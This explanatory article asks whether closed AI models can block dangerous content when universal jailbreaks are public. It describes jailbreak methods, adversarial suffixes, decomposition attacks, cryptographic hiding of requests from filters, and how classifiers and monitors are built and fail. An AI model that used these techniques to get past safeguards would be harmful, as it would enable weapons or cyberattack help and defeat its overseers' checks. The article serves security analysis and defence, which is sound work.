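# Can closed AI models prevent dangerous content when universal jailbreaks are public?

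## Closed models, safeguards and universal jailbreaks

Outsiders can use a closed AI model only through an app or a programming interface, because its developer keeps the underlying file private. The flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI are all closed. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. Developers of closed models give safety as one reason for keeping them closed, because whoever runs the model can refuse dangerous requests, filter answers, watch for patterns of abuse and ban users. These measures, whether inside the model or around it, are called safeguards. Since late 2022, however, people have kept finding jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to give harmful help that its safeguards should block. Many people who find jailbreaks post them online, and some of these jailbreaks work on a wide range of harmful requests.

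Researchers and developers therefore disagree about whether closed access still prevents anything. Some argue that public jailbreaks defeat it. Others argue that several imperfect safeguards combined still stop most of the people they need to stop. A third group would give the most dangerous abilities only to users the developer has vetted.

### Weights and points of control

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that developers adjust during training and that determine what the model produces from a given input. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Training produces a file of these weights, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model without asking its developer.

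Bengio and colleagues place the ways of releasing a model on a scale. At one end, nobody outside the company can use the model. The next step is a hosted app, such as a chatbot on a phone. After that is an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back. Some APIs also let customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. In all these cases, the developer keeps the weights. In more open releases, the developer publishes the weights, sometimes with the training code and data.

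The developer of a closed model can intervene at several points as the model handles a request. A classifier, a separate AI system that looks for harmful material, can block the request before the model answers it. The model may also refuse, if the developer has trained it to. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check that reasoning. Another classifier can screen the answer before the user sees it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what happens when a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, a model the company released in June 2026. The user gets a notice, and an older model takes over the request.

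Other controls work more slowly. The developer can see which account sent which request, so it can search past conversations for misuse, close accounts or limit some abilities to vetted users. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days for this reason, a policy that carries "real costs" with customers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. When someone reports a new jailbreak, the developer can retrain a classifier and deploy it for every user at once. It can also take the model offline.

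Publishing the weights removes nearly all of these safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that gating access, monitoring use and rolling back a release all depend on the developer still running the model. Their account is somewhat more credible because one of the two organisations behind it, the Chinese company Z.AI, releases open models. A downloaded model keeps only the safeguards its developer built into the weights, chiefly refusal training, and users can train that away. If a website deletes its copy of the file, other copies remain, and a fix reaches only those who choose to install it. Tse and colleagues also point out that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot undo the release.

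The contrast between closed and open-weight models is not absolute. A company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers can add filters, although an attacker can then look for another host. The largest open-weight models also need expensive hardware and some expertise to run. A closed model stays closed only as long as nobody steals its weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, though they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. Open release also has benefits that closed access lacks, including outside scrutiny, cheaper research and the option of keeping sensitive data on one's own machines.

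Closed access means that the developer holds the weights, which allows it to use these controls but doesn't ensure that it guards the model well. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a comparison by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested closed models from four companies and found very uneven protection.

### What makes a jailbreak universal

Bengio and colleagues use "jailbreaking" to mean wording a prompt so that it gets past a model's safeguards and elicits harmful material, without changing the model itself. Jailbreaks matter especially for closed models because attackers who cannot access the weights have little to work with except the prompt.

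The word "universal" has two senses here, which are often confused. In the first sense, a jailbreak is universal across requests, meaning an attacker can reuse it for one harmful question after another. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares such a jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information out of a model. He contrasts it with the one-off case in which a model "said something toxic". The difference matters because a serious harmful project takes many exchanges with the model, and an attacker who had to invent a new trick for each question would make slow progress.

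In the second sense, a jailbreak works across models, and the clearer word for this is "transferable". Attackers with a transferable jailbreak don't have to start again with each new product. FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a public jailbreak made for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A jailbreak that works on ten models may still unlock only one task, while one that unlocks every kind of request on a single model may fail on all its rivals.

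Even in the first sense, people who test models define a universal jailbreak differently. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the test requests in at least one of five danger areas. Each area has 72 requests, and an answer counts as a success only if automated graders find that it is compliant, relevant and contains enough of the specific harmful content being tested for. Anthropic reserves the term for a prompt that "unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviors", as opposed to a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one specific behaviour. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* applies it to techniques that override safeguards "across a range of harmful request categories". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a single prompt that, from a fresh chat, got answers to all five of a set of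 biosafety questions without triggering moderation. The reward was $25,000, which OpenAI later raised to $50,000.

A jailbreak that gets good answers to 80% of requests about explosives and fails on everything else would be universal by FAR.AI's measure. It would not meet the AI Security Institute's definition, which requires a range of categories, and it would not earn a reward from OpenAI, whose questions concern biology. Whether it meets Anthropic's definition depends on whether explosives count as a "class". A developer's claim that testers have found no universal jailbreak can therefore be true even when someone else has jailbroken the model.

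In June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, but Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Such disputes have pushed the industry towards grading jailbreaks instead of sorting them into two categories. A draft severity scale from Anthropic scores breadth by degree. In November, Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a common rating based on capability gain, scope and ease of use.

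Developers patch exact prompts that circulate widely, so a published jailbreak may no longer work as written. Timm and colleagues expected copied text to work poorly and used public sources as "a supply of mechanisms, not of ready-made attacks". In their account, the idea behind a prompt can still work once somebody has built a fresh version of it. Published jailbreaks are therefore more useful to people who can adapt them than to people who can only copy and paste.

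### The early history of shared jailbreaks

People began trading jailbreaks within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that users had shared on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, which came from 803 accounts. Most accounts posted only one, but 28 kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days. One Reddit forum about jailbreaking gained 12,800 members in six months. On the website JailbreakChat, visitors uploaded prompts, and others voted them up or down according to whether they worked. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes the site as a collection of universal jailbreaks.

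Shen and colleagues found five jailbreak prompts that succeeded 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading models at the time. The oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. After OpenAI released an update in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreak prompts they tested worked less than 10% of the time. But when the researchers changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 48% to 86%.

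People wrote these early jailbreaks by hand. In July 2023 Zou, Wang and colleagues showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that a computer could find them. They ran an automated search on small open-weight models, whose inner workings they could inspect, and found strings of text that made the models comply with many different harmful requests. The same strings also worked on closed models, which they could only query. The paper gave the debate the terms "universal", for attacks that work across many requests, and "transferable", for attacks that work across models. It also suggested that attackers could use open models to develop attacks on closed ones.

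Even in 2023, the strings transferred to closed models, but their success varied widely between models. The team tried 388 harmful requests. Without any attack, the closed models complied with at most 8% of them. One string raised the rate to 47.4% for GPT-3.5 and 29.1% for GPT-4. When the researchers counted a request as unlocked if any of several strings worked, the rates rose to 86.6% for GPT-3.5 and 46.9% for GPT-4. By the same measure, the rate was 66% for Google's PaLM-2, 47.9% for an early Claude model and 2.1% for Claude 2. The team suggested that OpenAI's models may have been easier targets because one of the open models used to find the strings had learned from ChatGPT's outputs.

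Defences have changed since then. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, wondered whether Anthropic had ever dealt with this class of attack, and pointed to the classifiers the company now places around its models.

### The content at stake

The argument over closed access concerns chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) weapons and cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues chose these areas because models are already highly capable in them and because developers have put the most effort into guarding against bioweapons and hacking. They reasoned that if safeguards are weak there, safeguards elsewhere are probably weak too.

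Most of what people call jailbreaking is much milder. In tests by Shen and colleagues, jailbreaks succeeded most often with political lobbying (85.5% across six models), legal opinions (79.4%) and pornography (76.1%). All three broke OpenAI's usage rules at the time, but none of them helps anyone kill large numbers of people, so a company has much less reason to spend money or annoy ordinary customers with false alarms to stop them. Anthropic does not even try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, the company's standing instructions to the model, because it publishes those instructions itself.

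The effort needed to jailbreak a model reflects these priorities. Davies reported that on one model his team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harmful request. He used this gap to explain why a company's safety documents can describe a model as robust while social media fills up with its toxic replies within days. A screenshot of a rude or obscene answer is very weak evidence about a model's bioweapons safeguards.

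Harmful requests are harder to distinguish from legitimate ones in cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers use many of the same skills. Anthropic's classifiers sort requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk work that could serve either side, low-risk work of the same kind, and benign tasks such as debugging. The company blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A jailbreak that works only on these requests bypasses a safeguard without obtaining anything dangerous.

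The short list of CBRNE and hacking also leaves out serious harms. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article on a benchmark by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, describes a pilot test of 27 models, most of them open-weight, without jailbreaks. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning and autonomous operations, which make up much more of a terrorist group's daily work. Still, the case for closed access rests mainly on preventing mass harm, so it should be judged on whether closed access does that.

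### From a public jailbreak to harm

A jailbreak posted on a public forum can cause harm only if several conditions hold. It must still work on the model the attacker is using, and it must cover the attacker's task. The model's answer must be good enough to use, and the attacker must not be stopped along the way. The attacker must also have no easier source of the same help.

Whether a jailbreak still works depends on how quickly the developer learns of it and how thoroughly the developer fixes the weakness it exploits. In November 2023, one update disabled most of a public collection of jailbreaks but left the underlying ideas usable. Universality matters because building a weapon means solving a series of problems, and a narrow jailbreak that helps with one leaves the rest unsolved. Developers also guard some subjects far more heavily than others, so a jailbreak that works across everyday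 forbidden topics may fail on the most dangerous ones.

Most tests measure whether the model complied and overlook the quality of its answer. Zou and colleagues, for example, counted any reasonable attempt at the harmful task as a success. The AI Security Institute cautions that compliance may not indicate risk, since it does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Jailbreaks can also make answers worse, a loss that researchers call the jailbreak tax. The risk ultimately depends on uplift, meaning how much further the model takes a person towards causing harm than the tools they already have, and a nonsensical answer provides no uplift even if it sounds confident.

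Longer projects also expose the attacker to more risk of detection, because each exchange with a closed model leaves a record and gives the developer another chance to notice and close the account. Developers cannot monitor an open model that runs on the attacker's own computer.

The last condition differs because it depends on what other tools offer. If a search engine or an unguarded open-weight model offers the same help, the harm may still happen, but the closed developer could not have prevented it. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw at that time would rank as severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The company's draft scale gives its lowest rating to any technique that adds nothing to existing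 tools, however broad or easy to find it is. The scale does not separately score the chance that the developer catches the user, so it leaves out part of the defence.

Simple arithmetic shows why people can agree on the facts about jailbreaks and still disagree about closed access. If an attacker has an independent 80% chance of getting past each of the first four conditions, the attacker gets past all four about 41% of the time. Weak barriers therefore add up, which favours the defender. But real attackers can retry, switch to another company's model or adapt a prompt that has stopped working, and a truly universal jailbreak solves the problem of coverage for every step of a project at once. A critic who says public jailbreaks have made closed access pointless must show that the first four conditions hold for the attackers who matter, or that an easier source exists. A defender of closed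 access must show that at least one of the four reliably fails on a model whose help those attackers cannot get elsewhere.

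## The case that public jailbreaks defeat closed access

Critics of closed access argue that its safeguards add very little safety if anyone can switch them off with a prompt copied from a forum, and that this does not justify the loss of openness and research. When a developer keeps its weights secret, outside researchers cannot examine the model's inner workings and customers cannot run it on their own machines. Secrecy also leaves a few companies to decide who may use the most capable systems.

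That argument joins a factual claim, that safeguards fail, to a policy conclusion, that developers may as well publish the weights. Some advocates of open weights accept both. The pseudonymous Pliny the Liberator has supported the factual claim for years by jailbreaking new models and posting the prompts, but withheld one in July 2026. Several of the researchers with the best evidence for the claim reject the conclusion. In *Dark LLMs*, Fire, Elbazis and colleagues (2025) warned about "dark LLMs", models that people have jailbroken or built without safeguards. They wanted stronger safeguards and considered open models the harder problem because nobody can recall a copy saved on a laptop.

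### A jailbreak that everyone can copy

Finding a jailbreak takes skill and time, but using one that somebody else has posted may take neither. If a specialist spends 500 hours finding a universal jailbreak and 1,000 people then use it, the search averages half an hour per user. Figures for how hard a model is to break therefore overstate its protection against later attackers, as long as the jailbreak keeps working.

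Fire and colleagues found that a jailbreak posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier still worked on many leading models, including commercial ones. They built a broader version that unlocked nearly every model they tried. When they reported it, several companies did not reply, and others said that such flaws fell outside their bug bounty programmes. One Reddit forum about jailbreaking ChatGPT had about 141,000 users by then. The paper, a short warning from May 2025, does not list the models or give success rates. It is good evidence that companies were neglecting published jailbreaks at the time, but weak evidence of what current safeguards can withstand.

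Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, warned in June 2026 that when hackers find a flaw in one company's system, someone usually exploits it soon afterwards in other systems with the same weakness.

### The defender must cover every phrasing

An attacker needs to find only one phrasing that the defenders failed to anticipate. Vassilev considers this problem worse for AI than for ordinary software because the input is human language, which offers practically limitless ways to hide a harmful purpose. In May 2026 he published a proof, modelled on Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of mathematical systems, that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt. The proof still applies if a developer adds a rule for each new jailbreak, because the longer list is also finite.

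Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reworded attack prompts in a way that a human reader would barely notice, and the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. They expect defences against a related attack, in which someone plants instructions in material the model reads, to remain a "perpetual whack-a-mole game". Willison, who discussed their work in June 2026, had written about the same kind of attack a year earlier that in application security "99% is a failing grade".

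If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who makes 300 has about a 95% chance. However, making 100 attempts on a closed model also leaves about 99 blocked requests in the developer's records.

### Harmful projects in harmless pieces

An attacker may not need a jailbreak. In a decomposition attack, someone splits a harmful task into harmless questions, asks them separately and combines the answers. A safeguard that checks each request on its own has no basis for blocking any of them, because ordinary users ask the same questions.

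*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) measured how much attackers gain when a weak model splits up a task, a stronger model answers the individual questions, and the weak model combines the answers. This got further than asking the stronger model outright, with a modest gain for questions about cyberattacks and a larger one for biology. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) extends the idea to agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. It splits 253 harmful tasks into three to nine steps each, six on average. No single step is meant to contain both the capability and the specific details that make the task harmful, and three separate guard models checked the steps out of context.

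Whoever splits a task must know enough to divide it sensibly and combine the results, though a weak model can evidently do some of that work.

Developers can respond by judging a user's requests together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) analyzes when this works. If a monitor correctly groups all of a project's requests, it can track what the attacker has learned and block the project before it is complete. Attackers can avoid this by spreading their questions over accounts that the developer cannot link. The developer can still catch them if ordinary requests arrive in familiar groups while the attackers' requests arrive in new ones. If ordinary requests also arrive in new groups that look the same, the developer must treat both alike, so any extra protection blocks more harmless requests.

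How well splitting works therefore depends partly on how easily people can open new accounts, which a closed developer can influence. The argument also doesn't depend on jailbreaks being public, since splitting would work just as well if nobody had ever posted one.

### Knowledge with good and bad uses

Safeguards are also hard to design because harmful and legitimate tasks often need the same knowledge. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, made this argument in June 2026 about a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. The model refused to review flawed code for security problems but agreed to repair it. Testers then turned the output, partly by hand, into scripts that checked the repairs. In a passage Willison quotes, Moussouris said that defenders do this every day and that the capability "cannot be removed without making the model worse at fixing bugs".

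Critics argue that closed models can refuse honest users while still helping attackers who disguise their requests as maintenance. The problem is most serious in cybersecurity. In areas where few people have a legitimate reason to ask, such as methods for making a pathogen more deadly, a developer can refuse almost every request without affecting many customers.

### A proof about models

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) expressed the critics' intuition mathematically in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They argue that if training makes a behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt can still bring it out.

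A language model assigns a probability to every possible text. Wolf and colleagues write this distribution, P, as a mixture of two parts:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is an ill-behaved part, P₊ is a well-behaved part, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before any prompt. The parts could correspond to different sources in the training data, some polite and some vicious. In this picture, refusal training makes α very small.

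A prompt changes the weights. After a prompt s, Bayes' rule gives the ill-behaved part a weight of

αP₋(s) / (αP₋(s) + (1 − α)P₊(s))

Text that is much more likely under P₋ than under P₊ therefore shifts the model towards P₋, and the model continues with similar text. Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence of the prompt is 150 times more likely under P₋. Three such sentences multiply the odds of P₋ by about 3.4 million, so the ill-behaved part outweighs the well-behaved part by more than three to one.

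The general theorem scores behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and assumes that the ill-behaved part has an average score no higher than some negative number γ. It also uses a number β for how far apart the two parts are, which is roughly the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio for each sentence. A ratio of 150 corresponds to a β of about 5. For any small margin ε, there is then a prompt that pushes the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is

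(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Because α appears only inside a logarithm, making bad behaviour far rarer lengthens the required prompt only slightly. With β at 5, a millionfold cut in α adds fewer than three sentences. For Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With ε at 0.1, those estimates imply prompts of about one to seven sentences. In their experiment on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the fitted values predicted about three sentences, close to the number needed in practice.

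Developers can force an attacker to use a longer prompt by giving the model a standing instruction to behave well or by choosing the best of several answers. In a conversation, the model's own refusals also push it back towards good behaviour. None of these measures rules out a successful prompt. Alignment training might even help the attacker in one respect, because β was about five times higher in the trained chat model than in the version without that training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that the training may have made bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out.

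The proof requires the ill-behaved part of the model, P₋, to stay ill-behaved after every prompt and to remain distinguishable from the rest as the text grows. People often summarise the result as if a non-zero probability of bad behaviour were enough. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that real models may not divide so neatly. Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so they built their prompts with a copy of the model that they had trained to misbehave. The behaviours they tested were agreeableness and hostility to immigration. The guarantee covers only the next sentence, so it doesn't show whether a long technical answer would be correct. A prompt that brings out one behaviour in one model need not be universal or work on other models.

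The theorem requires the model's weights to stay fixed while it answers, which is still how companies normally run their models in late 2026. But it covers only the model itself, and developers of closed models now add classifiers that can block an answer altogether. A prompt also cannot draw dangerous material out of a model that never learned it. Fire and colleagues want developers to keep harmful content out of the training data.

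### A proof about filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies the filters around a model, which makes it more relevant to current closed systems. Its main theorem concerns a filter that reads each prompt and decides whether to pass it on, and that must run significantly faster than the model. The filter's designers can query the model during training, but the filter has no access to the model's internals. The filter must also let ordinary prompts through, which rules out rejecting everything.

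The proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, which seals a message so that nobody can open it without doing a set amount of computation. The classic version uses a number n, the product of two secret primes, and a random number r. To open it, a computer must start with r and square it t times in a row, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time. The proof assumes that nobody can speed this up, even with many computers in parallel, unless they know the primes. The puzzle's maker knows them and can take a shortcut.

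In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle, which looks like a random string. The attacker then writes an ordinary text, using the string to make arbitrary choices such as which of several suitable words comes next. The resulting prompt looks innocent to anyone who has not solved the puzzle. The model in the proof recovers the string from the word choices, performs the t squarings to unlock the request, and obeys it. The filter does not have enough time to perform t squarings, so it cannot tell this prompt from an innocent one.

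Real chatbots do not process prompts this way. Ball and colleagues built the model for the proof, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They showed that no general method can produce a fast external filter that protects every possible model. The proof does not settle whether a given company's filter can be beaten, or how much effort that would take. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the results in claiming that they should hold for any filter-based system.

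Ball and colleagues also prove results against slower and more thorough filters. Two of these results require the model to cooperate with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by publishing its own key. That could describe a sabotaged model, but not one whose developer is trying to protect it. Another result covers filters that read both the prompt and the model's answer, and applies when the harm in an answer is very hard to recognise. Their example is a business plan that subtly steers a company away from certain kinds of client. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Instructions for a known type of weapon are probably closer to this easy case.

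The lack of access to the model's internals also matters. Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters alone cannot provide safety and that a system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. A closed model's developer holds the weights, so it can train the model's own judgment and build monitors that read its internal states. The theorem gives developers a reason to do both, and they can do so without publishing anything.

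### The cryptographic assumptions in late 2026

The main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. The versions with keys assume either public-key encryption or one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Nobody has proved any of these assumptions, and all of them would be in serious doubt if P equalled NP, meaning that computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Whether P equals NP was still an open question on 3 December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

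In October, OpenAI and then Anthropic released refutations of a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem takes exponential time to solve. As the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm takes time 2 to the power of roughly n log log n/√(log n) for a problem with n variables. This is less than exponential but far more than the polynomial time that would threaten cryptography in general. Ball and colleagues did not rely on the hypothesis.

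Lattices are the mathematical structures behind much of the newer encryption and some newer time-lock puzzles. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found a quantum attack that matters in theory for some structured lattices, but no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. The classic squaring puzzle looks less secure, because it depends on the same kind of number as RSA, an older encryption system that a large quantum computer could break. Zvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026) reports that unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic led the US National Security Agency to urge an immediate move to newer encryption. Zvi does not believe that anyone has "cracked" the existing systems, but outsiders cannot tell whether the findings affect the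 squaring puzzle.

No public evidence has overturned the assumptions, though they are less certain than in 2025. The dispute over jailbreaks depends little on them, because the gap between a weak filter and a strong model would remain even if someone broke every time-lock puzzle. In October 2025, Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues exploited that gap in practice. Quanta Magazine reports that they got forbidden information past the filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and Fairoze said they "didn't really use any actual cryptography".

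### From imperfect to pointless

The proofs show that perfect defence is impossible under their assumptions. They do not establish how long an attacker must search, how many people will succeed or how many the developer will catch first. Real safeguards differ widely in all three respects, even within one model. The AI Security Institute, for example, found that biological misuse took far longer to unlock than other harmful requests to the same model.

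Vassilev concludes from his proof that developers should search constantly for new jailbreaks, update their guardrails and limit the damage when an attack succeeds, until "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". This approach suits closed models better than open ones, because the developer of a closed model can update every user's safeguards at once.

The proofs don't support open weights either. Wolf and colleagues ran their experiments on open-weight models, and their theorem applies to open and closed models alike. Someone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards and split a project into any number of questions without being monitored. A closed model that can be jailbroken could therefore still be much safer than an open one of equal ability. If safeguards were worthless, a government or developer might reasonably decide to withhold the most dangerous models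 from the public, so the critics' factual claim supports withholding those models at least as well as it supports publishing their weights.

Critics can reply that safeguards needn't be perfect but must stop the people capable of causing great harm, who are likely to be patient. A filter that deters casual misuse may prevent nothing serious. Publishing jailbreaks strengthens this reply, because one skilled person can do the searching for everyone else. Closed access also burdens researchers and customers every day, but it helps only when it stops someone who would otherwise have succeeded and who can't get the same help from an open-weight model.

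This argument is better than the appeal to impossibility, but it depends on facts that a theorem can't establish. Either published jailbreaks would have to keep working on the most dangerous subjects, as the Reddit method did for seven months on the models that Fire and colleagues tested, or open models would have to offer much the same help as the best closed ones. If developers fix jailbreaks within days and open models lag well behind, keeping weights secret delays attackers and stops some of them, even though every safeguard eventually fails against someone.

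## The case that closed access works as a layered defence

Most people who defend closed access on safety grounds accept that someone will eventually get past any single safeguard. They argue that a developer can combine several imperfect safeguards so that an attacker has to beat all of them, which engineers call defence in depth. On this view, whether public jailbreaks exist matters less than how much each one unlocks, how hard it is to find and how long it keeps working.

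Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) sets out this position. The company suspected that no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks. It wrote that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks and that people will probably find universal ones too. It therefore aimed to make jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 either narrow or "very expensive" to produce, and to monitor use closely enough to catch attacks that succeeded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives a rough idea of what "very expensive" means. The company expected its cybersecurity classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by the best red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. It claimed only to have made the risk comparable to that of models already on the market.

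Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. Dianne Na Penn, its head of product management for research, told Fortune (2026) that the company released Fable 5 when it did largely because it felt more confident in its guardrails. Most of the detailed published figures on these safeguards also come from Anthropic's own tests.

The case for preferring narrow jailbreaks to universal ones depends on how many steps a dangerous project has. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, argue that non-experts need reliable and detailed help with nearly every step, because they cannot judge whether an answer is right. In their tests, the most successful red-teamer got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions, so they modelled an attacker with a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting a detailed answer at every step is then about 0.6%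 for a ten-step project (0.6 to the power of 10) and about 0.004% for a twenty-step one.

Sharma and colleagues present this as an illustration. It assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and it leaves out attackers who try again or find a missing step in a textbook. A universal jailbreak undermines that independence, because the prompt that unlocks one step will probably unlock the rest.

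### The layers and their gaps

Refusal training works inside the model, so it needs no extra computation and can use everything the model works out about a request. But a prompt that changes how the model interprets the request can prevent the refusal. When Sharma and colleagues tried thousands of machine-generated jailbreaks for chemical weapons questions on a Claude model with only this protection, it blocked 14% of them.

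A classifier that checks the prompt can stop a request before the model produces anything, but it misses requests that look harmless as written, including the separate pieces of a harmful project. A classifier that checks the answer catches some of these, because instructions for a weapon usually look dangerous even when the request didn't. This second check can fail if the attacker also gets the model to disguise its answer.

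Developers can also check what happens between the prompt and the answer. If a model has to decode a disguised request, the request may appear openly in its written reasoning, where a monitor can catch it. This works only if the reasoning is readable and complete. Anthropic found that the reasoning of Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, was denser and harder to interpret than that of its predecessors. A probe avoids this problem by checking the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. However, a probe can detect only the patterns it was trained to recognise.

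At launch, Anthropic's apps sent blocked Fable 5 requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Customers who connect their own software to the model get a refusal by default, though they can choose the fallback. With the fallback, an attacker whose request is blocked gets only the help the weaker model can give. In one test without safeguards, Mythos 5 turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 88.4% of attempts, and Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%.

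The fallback offers no protection until a classifier flags a problem, which can take a while. On ExploitBench, a test of attacks on the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns. An attacker might already have something useful by then.

The remaining layers work across conversations. Analysing the 30 days of stored Fable 5 data can reveal patterns that no single request shows. This happens after the model has answered, so it can stop a project partway but cannot take back what the attacker has already learned. Attackers can also evade both this analysis and bans by opening accounts that nobody can link. An update helps only after the developer has learned of the weakness.

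### How a classifier learns what to block

Anthropic's classifiers are language models, usually smaller than the one they guard. Their training starts from what the company calls a constitution, a set of written rules listing the kinds of content to allow and block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the research for general readers, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard and blocking recipes for mustard gas. The rules on chemical weapons permit explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medicines, but forbid help with obtaining or purifying restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues consider the list of permitted content essential for limiting false positives.

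The researchers then use a language model without refusal training to write the training examples, because an ordinary model would refuse to write many of them. It produces questions in each category and both harmful and harmless answers. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks to create more. They also have a model generate new attacks from descriptions of old ones, and they add harmless material so that the classifier learns what ordinary use looks like. When a new threat appears, they can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

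Answers are harder to screen than prompts because users expect to see text as the model produces it. If the developer checked only complete answers, it would have to make users wait or show them harmful text before blocking it. The answer classifier therefore runs after each token (a word or part of a word) and estimates the probability that the full answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

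To train this classifier, Sharma and colleagues minimise the following quantity:

L = λ × L_NTP + Σ L_BCE(y, p(y = 1 | t₁ … t_T′))

The label y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and p is the classifier's estimate of y after the first T′ tokens. L_BCE is a penalty that grows as p moves away from y, and the sum adds this penalty over every position in the answer. L_NTP is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly. It helps keep the classifier from fitting its training examples too closely, and λ sets its weight.

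In use, one high estimate ends the answer, and later low estimates cannot undo the block. The researchers begin training with the separate estimate at each token, which keeps the process stable, then gradually switch to the highest estimate so far to match this behaviour.

A good classifier can still fail if the software around it is faulty. During one test, a mistake in Anthropic's setup let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

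### The performance and cost of the 2025 system

Sharma and colleagues built two versions. Red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours on the prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, a rate too high for a commercial product.

For the second version, the team expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and used smaller classifiers. The success rate of machine-generated jailbreaks fell from 86% with refusal training alone to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

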